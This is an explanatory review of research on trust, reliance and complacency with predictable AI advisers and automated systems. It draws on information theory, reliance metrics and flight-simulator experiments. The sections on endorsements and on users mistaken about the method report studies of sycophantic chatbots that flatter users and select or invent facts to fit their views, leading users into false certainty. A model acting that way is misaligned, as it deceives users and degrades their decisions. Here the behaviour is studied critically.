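# Predictable AI advisers: how users' ability to anticipate the answers affects reliance and trust

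## What it means to predict an adviser and to rely on it appropriately

A predictable AI adviser is an AI system whose users can anticipate its advice in some respect. The adviser may be a chatbot, a program that flags suspicious X-rays or an autopilot that recommends a course. People who work with such a system for a while learn what to expect from it, and researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked how this familiarity affects their judgement. It might help them follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but it might also make them careless. The question is hard to answer partly because "predictable" can refer to several things a user knows, and because writers often use "trust" for both a feeling and an act.

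Suppose a woman plans to leave a salaried job and open a bakery with her savings. She is about to ask a chatbot for advice, and has asked it about a dozen earlier plans. Each time, it praised the idea, listed a few cautions and advised her to go ahead once she had six months' expenses in the bank. She could write its reply herself before asking.

So she can predict the answer, but she may not know how the adviser reaches it. She may guess the replies well for plans like those she has already tried and still have no idea whether the recommendation would change if her savings were half as large or the rent on the shop twice as high. She could also know the method without knowing the answer. If the adviser were a calculator that divides savings by monthly costs and recommends going ahead when the result exceeds six, she would understand it completely but could not say what it would recommend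 until she had added up her costs.

Knowing where the adviser goes wrong is different from knowing how it works or what it will answer. If friends who run food businesses have told her that the chatbot is good on budgets and bad on local licensing rules, she can predict at least the kinds of errors it will make, even if she knows nothing about how it works and can't say what it will answer about her own permit. She could also predict its advice to go ahead almost word for word without having any view on whether that advice is sound.

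Finally, the error rate may be steady. If one in five of the chatbot's answers about business plans is wrong each year, she knows how often to expect an error but not which answers will be wrong. Errors can also be predictable without the rate being steady. In a month when she asks mostly about permits, the share of wrong answers will rise, even though the chatbot fails on the same kinds of question as before.

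*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, in which a person can find no pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to take the advice every time when the adviser does better than the person on average, and never when it does worse. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are systematic. A known error rate therefore helps the bakery owner choose an adviser, but to overrule it at the right moment she needs to understand something about its errors or know something about the matter herself. A general-purpose chatbot's errors may be hard to understand in this way. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people struggled to infer how a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) would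 do in one field from its successes and failures in another.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Much of the vocabulary for describing such a user comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. They count automation as an agent, although philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on. They treat reliance as a behaviour, so a user relies on the adviser when she acts on its answer, whatever she feels about it.

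Lee and See base the link between trust and reliance on a general theory of behaviour by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, so a researcher who infers trust directly from behaviour will mistake these influences for trust.

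People also rely on advisers they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), 160 people estimated the calories in plates of food and could rely on themselves or on an AI agent. The study used a separate category, "inconsistency", for participants who relied on the party they trusted less. Trust reported in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about reliance, and vice versa.

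Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for, can lead to overreliance, and experiments with operators have tried to measure it.

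Lee and See trace such failures partly to trust that does not fit the system, and they describe this fit in several ways. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's actual capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is what they call distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95 of 100 budget questions and 50 of 100 permit questions, but the bakery owner's confidence in it is 80 per cent for budget questions and 75 per cent for permit questions. Her resolution is poor because her trust differs only slightly where the chatbot's capability differs a lot.

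Specificity is about what a user's trust attaches to. A user with high functional specificity has separate expectations of the chatbot for budgets and for permits, whereas one with low functional specificity applies a single impression of it to everything. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next, such as after a model update, while trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes.

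A user's confidence can be well calibrated overall but wrong for each type of question. If she asks about budgets and permits equally often, the chatbot is right 72.5 per cent of the time. Having 72.5 per cent confidence in every answer would match its overall accuracy, but would be too low for every budget question and far too high for every permit question. She can learn this kind of calibration from a steady error rate, but for resolution and functional specificity she has to know something about which types of question the chatbot gets wrong.

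### What the trust rests on

Lee and See also ask what information trust rests on, drawing on research about couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in Close Relationships*, surveyed established couples and distinguished three bases of trust. Predictability is the consistency of a partner's specific behaviour, judged from past experience. Dependability rests on qualities of character that justify confidence when there is a risk of being hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will be caring and responsive in the future, beyond what past experience can establish. Rempel and colleagues expected trust in a relationship to develop from predictability towards faith.

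Their questionnaire, the *Trust Scale*, has 17 statements, among them "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner" for predictability. One of the statements about faith describes feeling comfortable telling a partner shameful things without knowing how he or she will react. Another describes knowing, before saying anything, that the partner will respond lovingly. Faith, as the scale measures it, is confidence in the partner's goodwill, which people can have whether or not they can predict the partner's reaction.

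In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* (2025), Rempel describes the study as seriously under-powered by today's standards and its results as preliminary. The three bases are safer to treat as a classification than as a proven sequence. He has since distinguished distrust, which is confidently expecting a bad outcome, from truly low trust, which is not knowing what to expect. (Lee and See use "distrust" differently, to mean trust that falls short of capability.) If the bakery owner is certain that the chatbot will praise any plan she shows it, she predicts it perfectly and, in Rempel's sense, may distrust it for that reason.

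For machines, Lee and See replace predictability, dependability and faith with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably it serves the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The bakery owner might trust the chatbot because its earlier replies proved sound, because she understands how it weighs savings against costs, or because she believes the company built it to help people plan.

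Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but when they sort earlier authors' terms into their three bases of trust, they put one author's "predictability" under process. The ambiguity is understandable, since people can predict what a machine will do either from its record or from understanding how it works. Understanding how it works should be the better guide to cases unlike those in the record. Lee and See observe that people guess at a machine's process from the performance they have watched, and estimate its performance from what they know of its process. They add that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but fragile when it has only one. If that holds for chatbots, a user who has learned only a chatbot's usual answers may lose her trust at the first unexpected one.

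### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because one can tell the difference. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have the user answer a question alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. They count only the cases in which the user's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. If the advice matches the user's first answer and she keeps that answer, the researchers can't tell whether she relied on the adviser or on herself.

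From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched to it ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user kept her answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong.

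Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. For example, three users might answer yes-or-no questions with the same adviser. Each user's first answer is wrong when the advice is right on 30 questions, and right when the advice is wrong on 20.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 30) | 24 | 27 | 30 |
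| Resisted wrong advice (of 20) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Final answers correct (of 50) | 32 (64%) | 31 (62%) | 32 (64%) |
| Final answers matching the advice (of 50) | 36 (72%) | 43 (86%) | 48 (96%) |

Ben follows seven more pieces of advice than Anna, three of them right and four wrong. He therefore does better on the first ratio and worse on the second, and his accuracy is almost the same as hers. Clara is as accurate as Anna although she follows nearly all the wrong advice. Her accuracy depends on the adviser being right in most of the cases where they disagree. With 20 cases of right advice and 30 of wrong advice, and the same ratios, Anna would give 28 correct answers and Clara 23. The agreement rate is no better a measure than accuracy, because it counts all seven of Ben's extra pieces of advice alike.

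Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same complaint about the research itself. They reviewed 22 experiments that claimed to measure appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the rate of agreement with the AI, and eight the rate of switching to its answer. The reviewers argue that none of these measures can show whether people told right advice from wrong. Ten studies used relative AI reliance. Another ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the user would have given that answer anyway.

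The two ratios have to be read together, because a high score on only one of them proves little. Someone who switched at random in 80 per cent of disputes would score 0.80 and 0.20. In general, the ratios add up to 1 when a person follows right and wrong advice equally often. Anna's add up to 1.2, and Ben's and Clara's each add up to 1.1. A sum above 1 does not show that the user understands the adviser, because a person can also achieve it by keeping the answers she feels sure of.

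Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that the researchers had arranged to be wrong on half of them. When plain advice contradicted a participant's correct or incorrect first answer, the participant switched in about 30 per cent of cases where the advice was right (a relative AI reliance of 0.30) and about 28 per cent where it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). The researchers take the 0.72 as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. In the group that also saw the words behind the program's verdict highlighted, which showed them something of its method, relative AI reliance was 0.39 and relative self-reliance 0.69. The rise in AI reliance was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the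 small fall in self-reliance could easily be chance. Neither group met the researchers' stricter test of appropriate reliance, which requires the person with advice to outperform both the person alone and the program alone.

Participants got feedback on two practice reviews and none afterwards, so they had little chance to learn to predict the program. Raees and Papangelis find that this is common, with most studies measuring single encounters and few following reliance as it develops. The method also assumes that the user's initial answer is her own, which may not hold when the adviser is predictable. If the bakery owner already knows what the chatbot will recommend, that knowledge may have shaped her first answer. When that answer matches the advice, the method treats the case as confirmation and excludes it.

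These measures are also hard to apply to conversations with chatbots, for other reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or use one paragraph and discard the next, and that over many turns nobody can say where the influence began. Advice about careers or relationships often has no agreed right answer to score it against. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes instead, so that overreliance would mean relying on the system and failing to reach one's goal. Judging advice about a bakery this way could take a year or more, and the shop might still fail for reasons unrelated to the advice.

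## What theory says an anticipated answer is worth

If the bakery owner can write the chatbot's reply before she asks for it, she may learn nothing by reading it. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces uncertainty, makes this idea exact. It also shows that knowing how an adviser works usually makes its answers more informative, while being able to predict those answers limits how much a user can learn from them.

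### The information in an answer

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a person is about an outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is zero when she already knows the answer and highest when both answers seem equally likely to her. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If she gives "yes" a probability of p, her entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

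which comes to 0.97 when she is 60 per cent sure, 0.47 at 90 per cent, 0.29 at 95 and 0.08 at 99.

Let S be the truth, A the adviser's answer, and K everything the user already knows, including what she has learned about the adviser. A vertical bar means "given", so H(S|K) is her uncertainty about the truth before she reads the answer, and H(S|A,K) is her average uncertainty afterwards. The information the answer adds is the difference, H(S|K) − H(S|A,K).

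There is another way to write this difference. Her uncertainty about the truth and the answer together does not depend on which of them she learns first, so

H(S|K) + H(A|S,K) = H(A|K) + H(S|A,K)

and therefore

information added = H(S|K) − H(S|A,K) = H(A|K) − H(A|S,K)

H(A|K) is the user's uncertainty about what the adviser will answer. The information she gains from the answer can't exceed it, because the term subtracted from it is never negative. A user who is 95 per cent sure how the adviser will answer a yes-or-no question can gain at most 0.29 bit on average, and one who is certain gains nothing. This limit matters when she can predict the answer because the adviser would give it whatever the truth was. If she can predict it because she and the adviser both know the truth, she has little left to learn anyway.

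H(A|S,K) is the uncertainty she would still have about the answer if someone had already told her the truth. It is high when the answers vary for reasons unrelated to the truth, or for reasons she doesn't know about. Suppose the chatbot forecasts profit after tax when a user happens to mention tax, and before tax otherwise. The variation looks like noise to her until she notices the pattern. Then she can correct for it and learn more from the same forecasts. Learning an adviser's method can never lower the average information she gets from its answers, provided knowing the method gives her no information about the case itself.

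An adviser whose method a user knows adds nothing if she also has all the facts it uses, because she could work out the answer herself. It is most informative when it has facts she lacks, as with a program that checks the council's register and reports whether premises have a food licence.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose a user's views about business plans are right 60 per cent of the time, and she asks a chatbot whether it agrees. An agreeable chatbot endorses 95 per cent of her right views and 90 per cent of her wrong ones. A selective chatbot endorses 90 per cent of her right views and 20 per cent of her wrong ones.

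Out of 100 views, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The agreeable chatbot endorses 57 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, so 61 per cent of the views it endorses are right. The selective chatbot endorses 54 right views and 8 wrong ones, so 87 per cent of the views it endorses are right.

| | Agreeable chatbot | Selective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her views it endorses | 93% | 62% |
| Uncertainty about its answer, H(A\|K) | 0.366 bit | 0.958 bit |
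| Uncertainty left if she knew the truth, H(A\|S,K) | 0.359 bit | 0.570 bit |
| Information added | about 0.01 bit | about 0.39 bit |
| Chance that she is right after an endorsement | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Chance that she is right after an objection | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Share of final decisions right if she follows it | 61% | 86% |

The selective chatbot is far more informative than the other, even though it objects to twice as many of her right views and is more erratic, meaning that its answer would be harder to guess for someone who knew the truth. It is more informative because someone who does not know the truth would find its answer much harder to guess.

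A user can often check easily whether a chatbot is agreeable. Batista and Griffiths (2026) remark in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot will probably give an affirming reply whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If the bakery owner asks again, describing her plan as a friend's and saying she doubts it, and the chatbot now agrees with the doubts, she learns more from the two replies together than from either alone.

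### An adviser that is always wrong

An adviser that gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question is as useful as an infallible one, provided the user knows it is always wrong. She can take the opposite of whatever it recommends and be right every time, so its answer removes all 0.97 bit of her uncertainty. The least useful adviser on such questions is right half the time whatever the truth is, since neither following its answers nor reversing them beats a coin toss.

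She does have to know whether the adviser is always right or always wrong. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she learns nothing from an endorsement, although she could find out which is true by verifying one case. Inverting the advice of an always-wrong adviser is also much less informative when there are more than two options. With four equally likely answers, knowing that one is wrong rules out only that one, which gives her 0.42 of the 2 bits she needs.

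Experiments with consistently wrong chatbots can show whether people really reverse bad advice in this way. Political scientists have found that some voters similarly like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which this seemingly irrational response would be rational.

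### Users who are mistaken about the method

All these calculations assume that the user knows how often the adviser endorses right and wrong views. If she mistakes the agreeable chatbot for the selective one, a single endorsement raises her confidence from 60 to 87 per cent, when it should raise it only to 61. After three endorsements she is 99 per cent sure, when she should be 64 per cent sure. Even the 64 per cent figure assumes that the three replies are independent, and repeated replies from one chatbot about one plan seldom are. The predictability of the answers protects her only if she notices it and draws the right conclusion.

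Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Their imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the world as it is, and her beliefs would approach the truth. A sycophantic one draws its examples from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, and she takes them for independent evidence. Averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis after the reply is what it was before, so the group has made no progress. Yet an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit her idea becomes steadily more certain of it. She need not be vain or prone to wishful thinking. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses its examples. (The researchers also tested the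 prediction, on 557 people.)

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to test whether a warning would solve this. The simulated user starts with even odds on two hypotheses. In each round she voices one of them, with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which points towards the truth 60 per cent of the time, and reports one. When it is impartial, it picks at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis.

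A user who believed the chatbot was impartial almost never fell into false certainty when it really was impartial. The rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts lowered the rate, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot, because it could still select which true facts to report. A user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and so estimated its sycophancy and the truth together, fell into false certainty less often but was still vulnerable.

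A user who starts at even odds and has an exactly correct model of the chatbot will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, however the chatbot selects its facts. The simulated user in that result could do worse because she was unsure how sycophantic the chatbot was. Knowing that a chatbot may flatter therefore protects a user much less than knowing how often it does.

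### Advisers with a known bias

The simulation's numbers also show the value of fully knowing a chatbot's bias. Suppose the chatbot never invents facts, but reports one that supports the user's view if either of the two facts does, and she knows this. A supporting fact should raise her confidence in her view from 50 to 57 per cent, a little less than the 60 per cent that an impartial report would justify. A contrary fact should give her 69 per cent confidence in the opposite view, since it means that neither fact supported hers.

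In political science, Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should prefer sources that lean towards what she already favours, even if they are no cheaper and she takes no pleasure in hearing them agree. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

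Suppose the bakery owner thinks it 80 per cent likely that her plan is sound, and will go ahead if it is more likely sound than not. A neutral adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, whether the plan is sound or unsound. If he objects, the chance that the plan is sound falls to 57 per cent, and she goes ahead anyway. An enthusiast for small businesses endorses 95 per cent of sound plans and 60 per cent of unsound ones. If he objects, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and she gives up the plan. Consulting the enthusiast raises her chance of deciding correctly from 80 to 84 per cent, while consulting the neutral adviser doesn't change it.

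The neutral adviser is slightly better than the enthusiast when measured by entropy, at 0.12 bit to 0.11. Information about the truth has practical value only when it can change what someone does. But Calvert's argument doesn't justify the agreeable chatbot, because the chatbot endorses right and wrong views at nearly the same rate. It objects about half as often as the enthusiast, and its objections are much weaker evidence.

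Human advisers may also adjust what they say to how they expect the listener to take it. The classic treatment is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. Suppose a shopfitter knows the right sum for the bakery owner to spend on her premises, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £100,000. He would like her to spend £10,000 more than the right sum. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what that person would prefer her to spend.

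He will not simply name the right sum, since if she believed him he would gain by naming a higher one. Nor can she just subtract £10,000, because he would then add £20,000. Crawford and Sobel show that what survives in equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing strategy, is a report of the range in which the truth lies. At best, the shopfitter can tell her whether the right sum is above or below £30,000, and she spends the middle of the range, £65,000 or £15,000. When the right sum is exactly £30,000 he would like her to spend £40,000, and as both figures are £25,000 away from that, he has no reason to mislead her. If he wanted her to overspend by only £1,000, he could convey up to seven ranges. At £25,000 or more he could convey nothing at all. This fits their general result that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as preferences become more similar. (Kono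 and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

Shared preferences also do not guarantee that an adviser is worth consulting. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, consider a leader with two potential advisers. One shares her politics but may only repeat what she can learn elsewhere, while the other is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first do best to exclude her ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. She should replace the informed adviser with her ally only if the bias grows further.

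A predictable bias loses information only when it gives the same answer to cases that should get different ones. If a machine always added exactly £10,000 to its estimates, the user could subtract it and recover the unbiased figure, just as with a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high. But if a chatbot gives good and bad plans the same praise, no correction will let the user tell from its answers which plans are good.

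### The price of checking

Even a well-informed adviser is sometimes wrong, so the user has to decide whether its answers are worth checking. Suppose an adviser errs in 2 per cent of cases, an undetected error costs 100, and a check costs 5 and always finds the error. Checking every answer costs 5 a case, compared with an average of 2 for checking none. If the error rate is steady and is all the user knows, she should therefore check nothing, even though an observer might call her careless.

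Suppose that all the errors fall in a tenth of the cases, where one answer in five is wrong, and that she can recognise those cases, as the bakery owner might recognise questions about permits. If she checks only those, she catches every error at an average cost of 0.5 per case. A check is worthwhile wherever the chance of error exceeds 5 per cent, which is the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error. She therefore doesn't need to identify the error-prone cases perfectly. If the tenth she can recognise contains half the errors, checking it brings her total cost to 1.5 per case. If it contains only a quarter of them, she gains nothing by checking it.

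Knowing where the errors fall is worth more than knowing how many there are. If she knows only the rate, she can't get her loss below 2. If she knows which tenth is error-prone but doesn't know the rate, she can check all of it and keep her loss to at most 0.5. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that the same holds for the decision whether to use an adviser at all, in the case of AI systems that do well on one task and fail on another that looks similar. Gans compares such a system to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, where the long ones are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she accepts nothing above 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge unless she can see the pylons, in which case she can use the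 short spans and avoid the long ones.

In the full model, the AI system gives exact answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, less reliably the further a question is from a point. A user who can't see where the points are should use the system only if its average squared error is below what she can tolerate. A user who can see how reliable each answer is always gains something on average. When that error equals the tolerable level, the first user gains nothing, while by Gans's formula the second gets about 34 per cent of what a perfect adviser would give her. Gans calls the second user "calibrated", though in Lee and See's terms her advantage is resolution. This advantage shrinks as the system becomes good enough to use without knowing how reliable each answer is. Gans also finds that people will be slow to learn where the system is weak when tasks vary in many ways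 at once.

The calculation changes with the stakes. If an error cost 300, checking nothing would cost 6 a case, and a user with no idea where the errors fall should check everything. The calculation also depends on the error rate staying at 2 per cent, and a user who has stopped checking will be slow to notice if it rises. Her first impression may also mislead her. An adviser that errs in 2 per cent of cases has an even chance of getting through its first 34 without a mistake. One that errs in 6 per cent, often enough to justify checking everything, still has a 12 per cent chance of making no mistakes in those 34 cases. Occasional checks are worth their cost just to keep the estimate of the error rate up to date.

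These considerations make complacency hard to diagnose, because a diagnosis depends on knowing the optimal rate of checking. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes that rate as very difficult to define for someone supervising an automated system. A missed failure is weak evidence of complacency, since even a person who checks at the optimal rate will miss some. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor system design.

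Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so the simple sums above may not generalise. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people using automation whose reliability was constant and high had monitored it less efficiently than the model's best pattern. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency.

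### What the calculations leave out

Advice includes more than a conclusion. The bakery owner may know that the chatbot will tell her to go ahead, but not that it will mention the cost of extracting fumes from an oven. The formula can account for this if A stands for the whole reply, and a reply with a predictable conclusion may then be quite informative. How much she learns depends on whether she could also have predicted the cautions.

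The theory also assumes that she remembers everything she knows and has worked out all that follows from it. People actually make slips and forget things, so a calculator is useful to someone who understands arithmetic, and a checklist is useful to a pilot who knows it by heart. Under the theory's assumption, both would be worthless. A chatbot that always asks whether she has six months' expenses in the bank may help her in the same way as these tools, even after she has learned to expect the question.

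People also do not always act on what they have worked out. Chandra and colleagues cite the chat transcripts of two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still became more delusional. Similarly, an operator monitoring a machine might know how often to check a display and still check it too rarely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, link complacency to how people direct their attention, and report that it affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

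## Experiments with operators of automated systems

Much of the evidence that a consistent machine makes people careless comes from a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people, who each took part in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the instruments for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with alternating reliability.

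### Constant and alternating reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same design, tested with 24 adults, in more detail. Each participant had four gauges on the screen. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments, each shifting a pointer away from the centre of its gauge. When the routine detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the routine corrected the fault in four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.

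The routine detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) at the high level of reliability and nine (56.25 per cent) at the low level, leaving the rest to the participant. Half the participants with constant reliability had the high level and half had the low level. The other participants alternated between the two levels, so the average was about 72 per cent in both conditions.

The difference between the conditions was not significant in the first ten minutes but was significant in every later block. With alternating reliability, participants were catching more than 80 per cent of the routine's failures after the fourth block. With constant reliability, the detection rate stayed low. Lee and See cite a related experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), also under constant reliability. People whose questionnaire answers suggested a strong tendency to complacency detected 53.4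 per cent of failures, and the others detected 18.7 per cent. The people whose attitudes seemed to put them most at risk did better, which is another reason not to infer reliance from reported trust.

People with the poor routine, who had to catch seven failures in each block, did not detect a significantly larger share of them than people with the better routine, who had to catch two. This surprised the researchers. If participants had relaxed because the routine performed well, those with the poor one should have relaxed less. The result suggests that the routine's steady performance mattered more than its quality, although the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have been missed.

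The researchers held the error rate steady, but participants may not have known what it was. The instructions said only that the routine was not completely reliable. The pointer returned to the centre immediately when a participant caught a failure, and the fault disappeared by itself after ten seconds if nobody did. Participants who had stopped looking at the gauges therefore had little chance of learning how many failures they had missed, and those with the poor routine could have believed they had a good one. That might be why the two groups performed alike.

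In the alternating condition, reliability changed every ten minutes, so a participant who noticed the pattern could have foreseen the next change. The experiment compared this condition with one in which reliability stayed constant. It did not test what people would do if reliability varied at random. In neither condition could anyone predict which malfunction the automated routine would miss.

The researchers had expected this result because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and each later encounter that goes the same way strengthens that view. If the device's behaviour keeps changing, they have more reason to keep an open mind about how good it is.

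For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers shut the routine off, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. People who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others, even though everyone had been similarly good at the task by hand during training. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could do similar harm with automation that is at least 99 per cent reliable, but they had no direct evidence for this because their best routine detected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions.

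### Competition for attention

In the other experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993, participants' only task was to watch the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant or alternating. Evidently, people could see the failures when they looked, and constant reliability alone did not stop them from looking.

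This result is central to the attentional account of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete for a person's attention with an automated one. In the flight simulation, the target drifts as soon as the operator neglects it, so she has to keep attending to it. The gauges seldom seem to need attention, because the routine deals with most malfunctions and the green light stays on when it misses one. Each time she checks the gauges and finds nothing wrong, her tracking becomes a little less accurate for no visible benefit, so she checks less often. She then sees fewer of the failures that might have persuaded her to check more.

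Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. This bias produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation. According to their review, the bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

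The flight simulation measured only errors of omission. The bakery owner is more at risk of errors of commission, because her chatbot's errors come as advice she might follow. She is more like the people who only watched the gauges when she reads that advice with nothing else to attend to, and more like the busy operators when she asks for it while serving customers.

The attentional account explains why people check less, but it doesn't show whether they check too little. As the previous section showed, that depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. The researchers assigned no penalty to missing a malfunction. They told participants to supervise the routine, but also to focus on tracking and fuel because the routine would handle the gauges, so a participant who hardly looked at the gauges could say she had done as they asked.

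Two of the results make this defence less convincing. People with alternating reliability did just as well at tracking and fuel management as those with constant reliability, and responded to malfunctions just as fast, so the group that missed more failures seems to have gained nothing in return. People with the poor routine also had much more to gain from looking at the gauges than people with the good one, yet they caught no larger share of failures. Nobody can say how often people should have looked without knowing how serious a miss was, but it is hard to find a level of seriousness that would justify both groups in looking equally often.

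### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Another series of experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in which operators could run the pumps themselves or leave them to automatic control. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and recorded how they used it. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

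This inverse relation between trust and monitoring could reflect either complacency or good sense, since a capable machine needs less checking. It would be worrying only if trust did not match the machine's capability. In these experiments, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. The operators' trust therefore had some functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, although they distinguished between components better than between the functions of a single component.

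A lasting fault gives operators a chance to learn its effects. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which a fault at first drove trust to its lowest point. Trust then partly recovered while the fault was still present. Jieun Lee adds that recovery depends on how large and how variable the fault is. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials.

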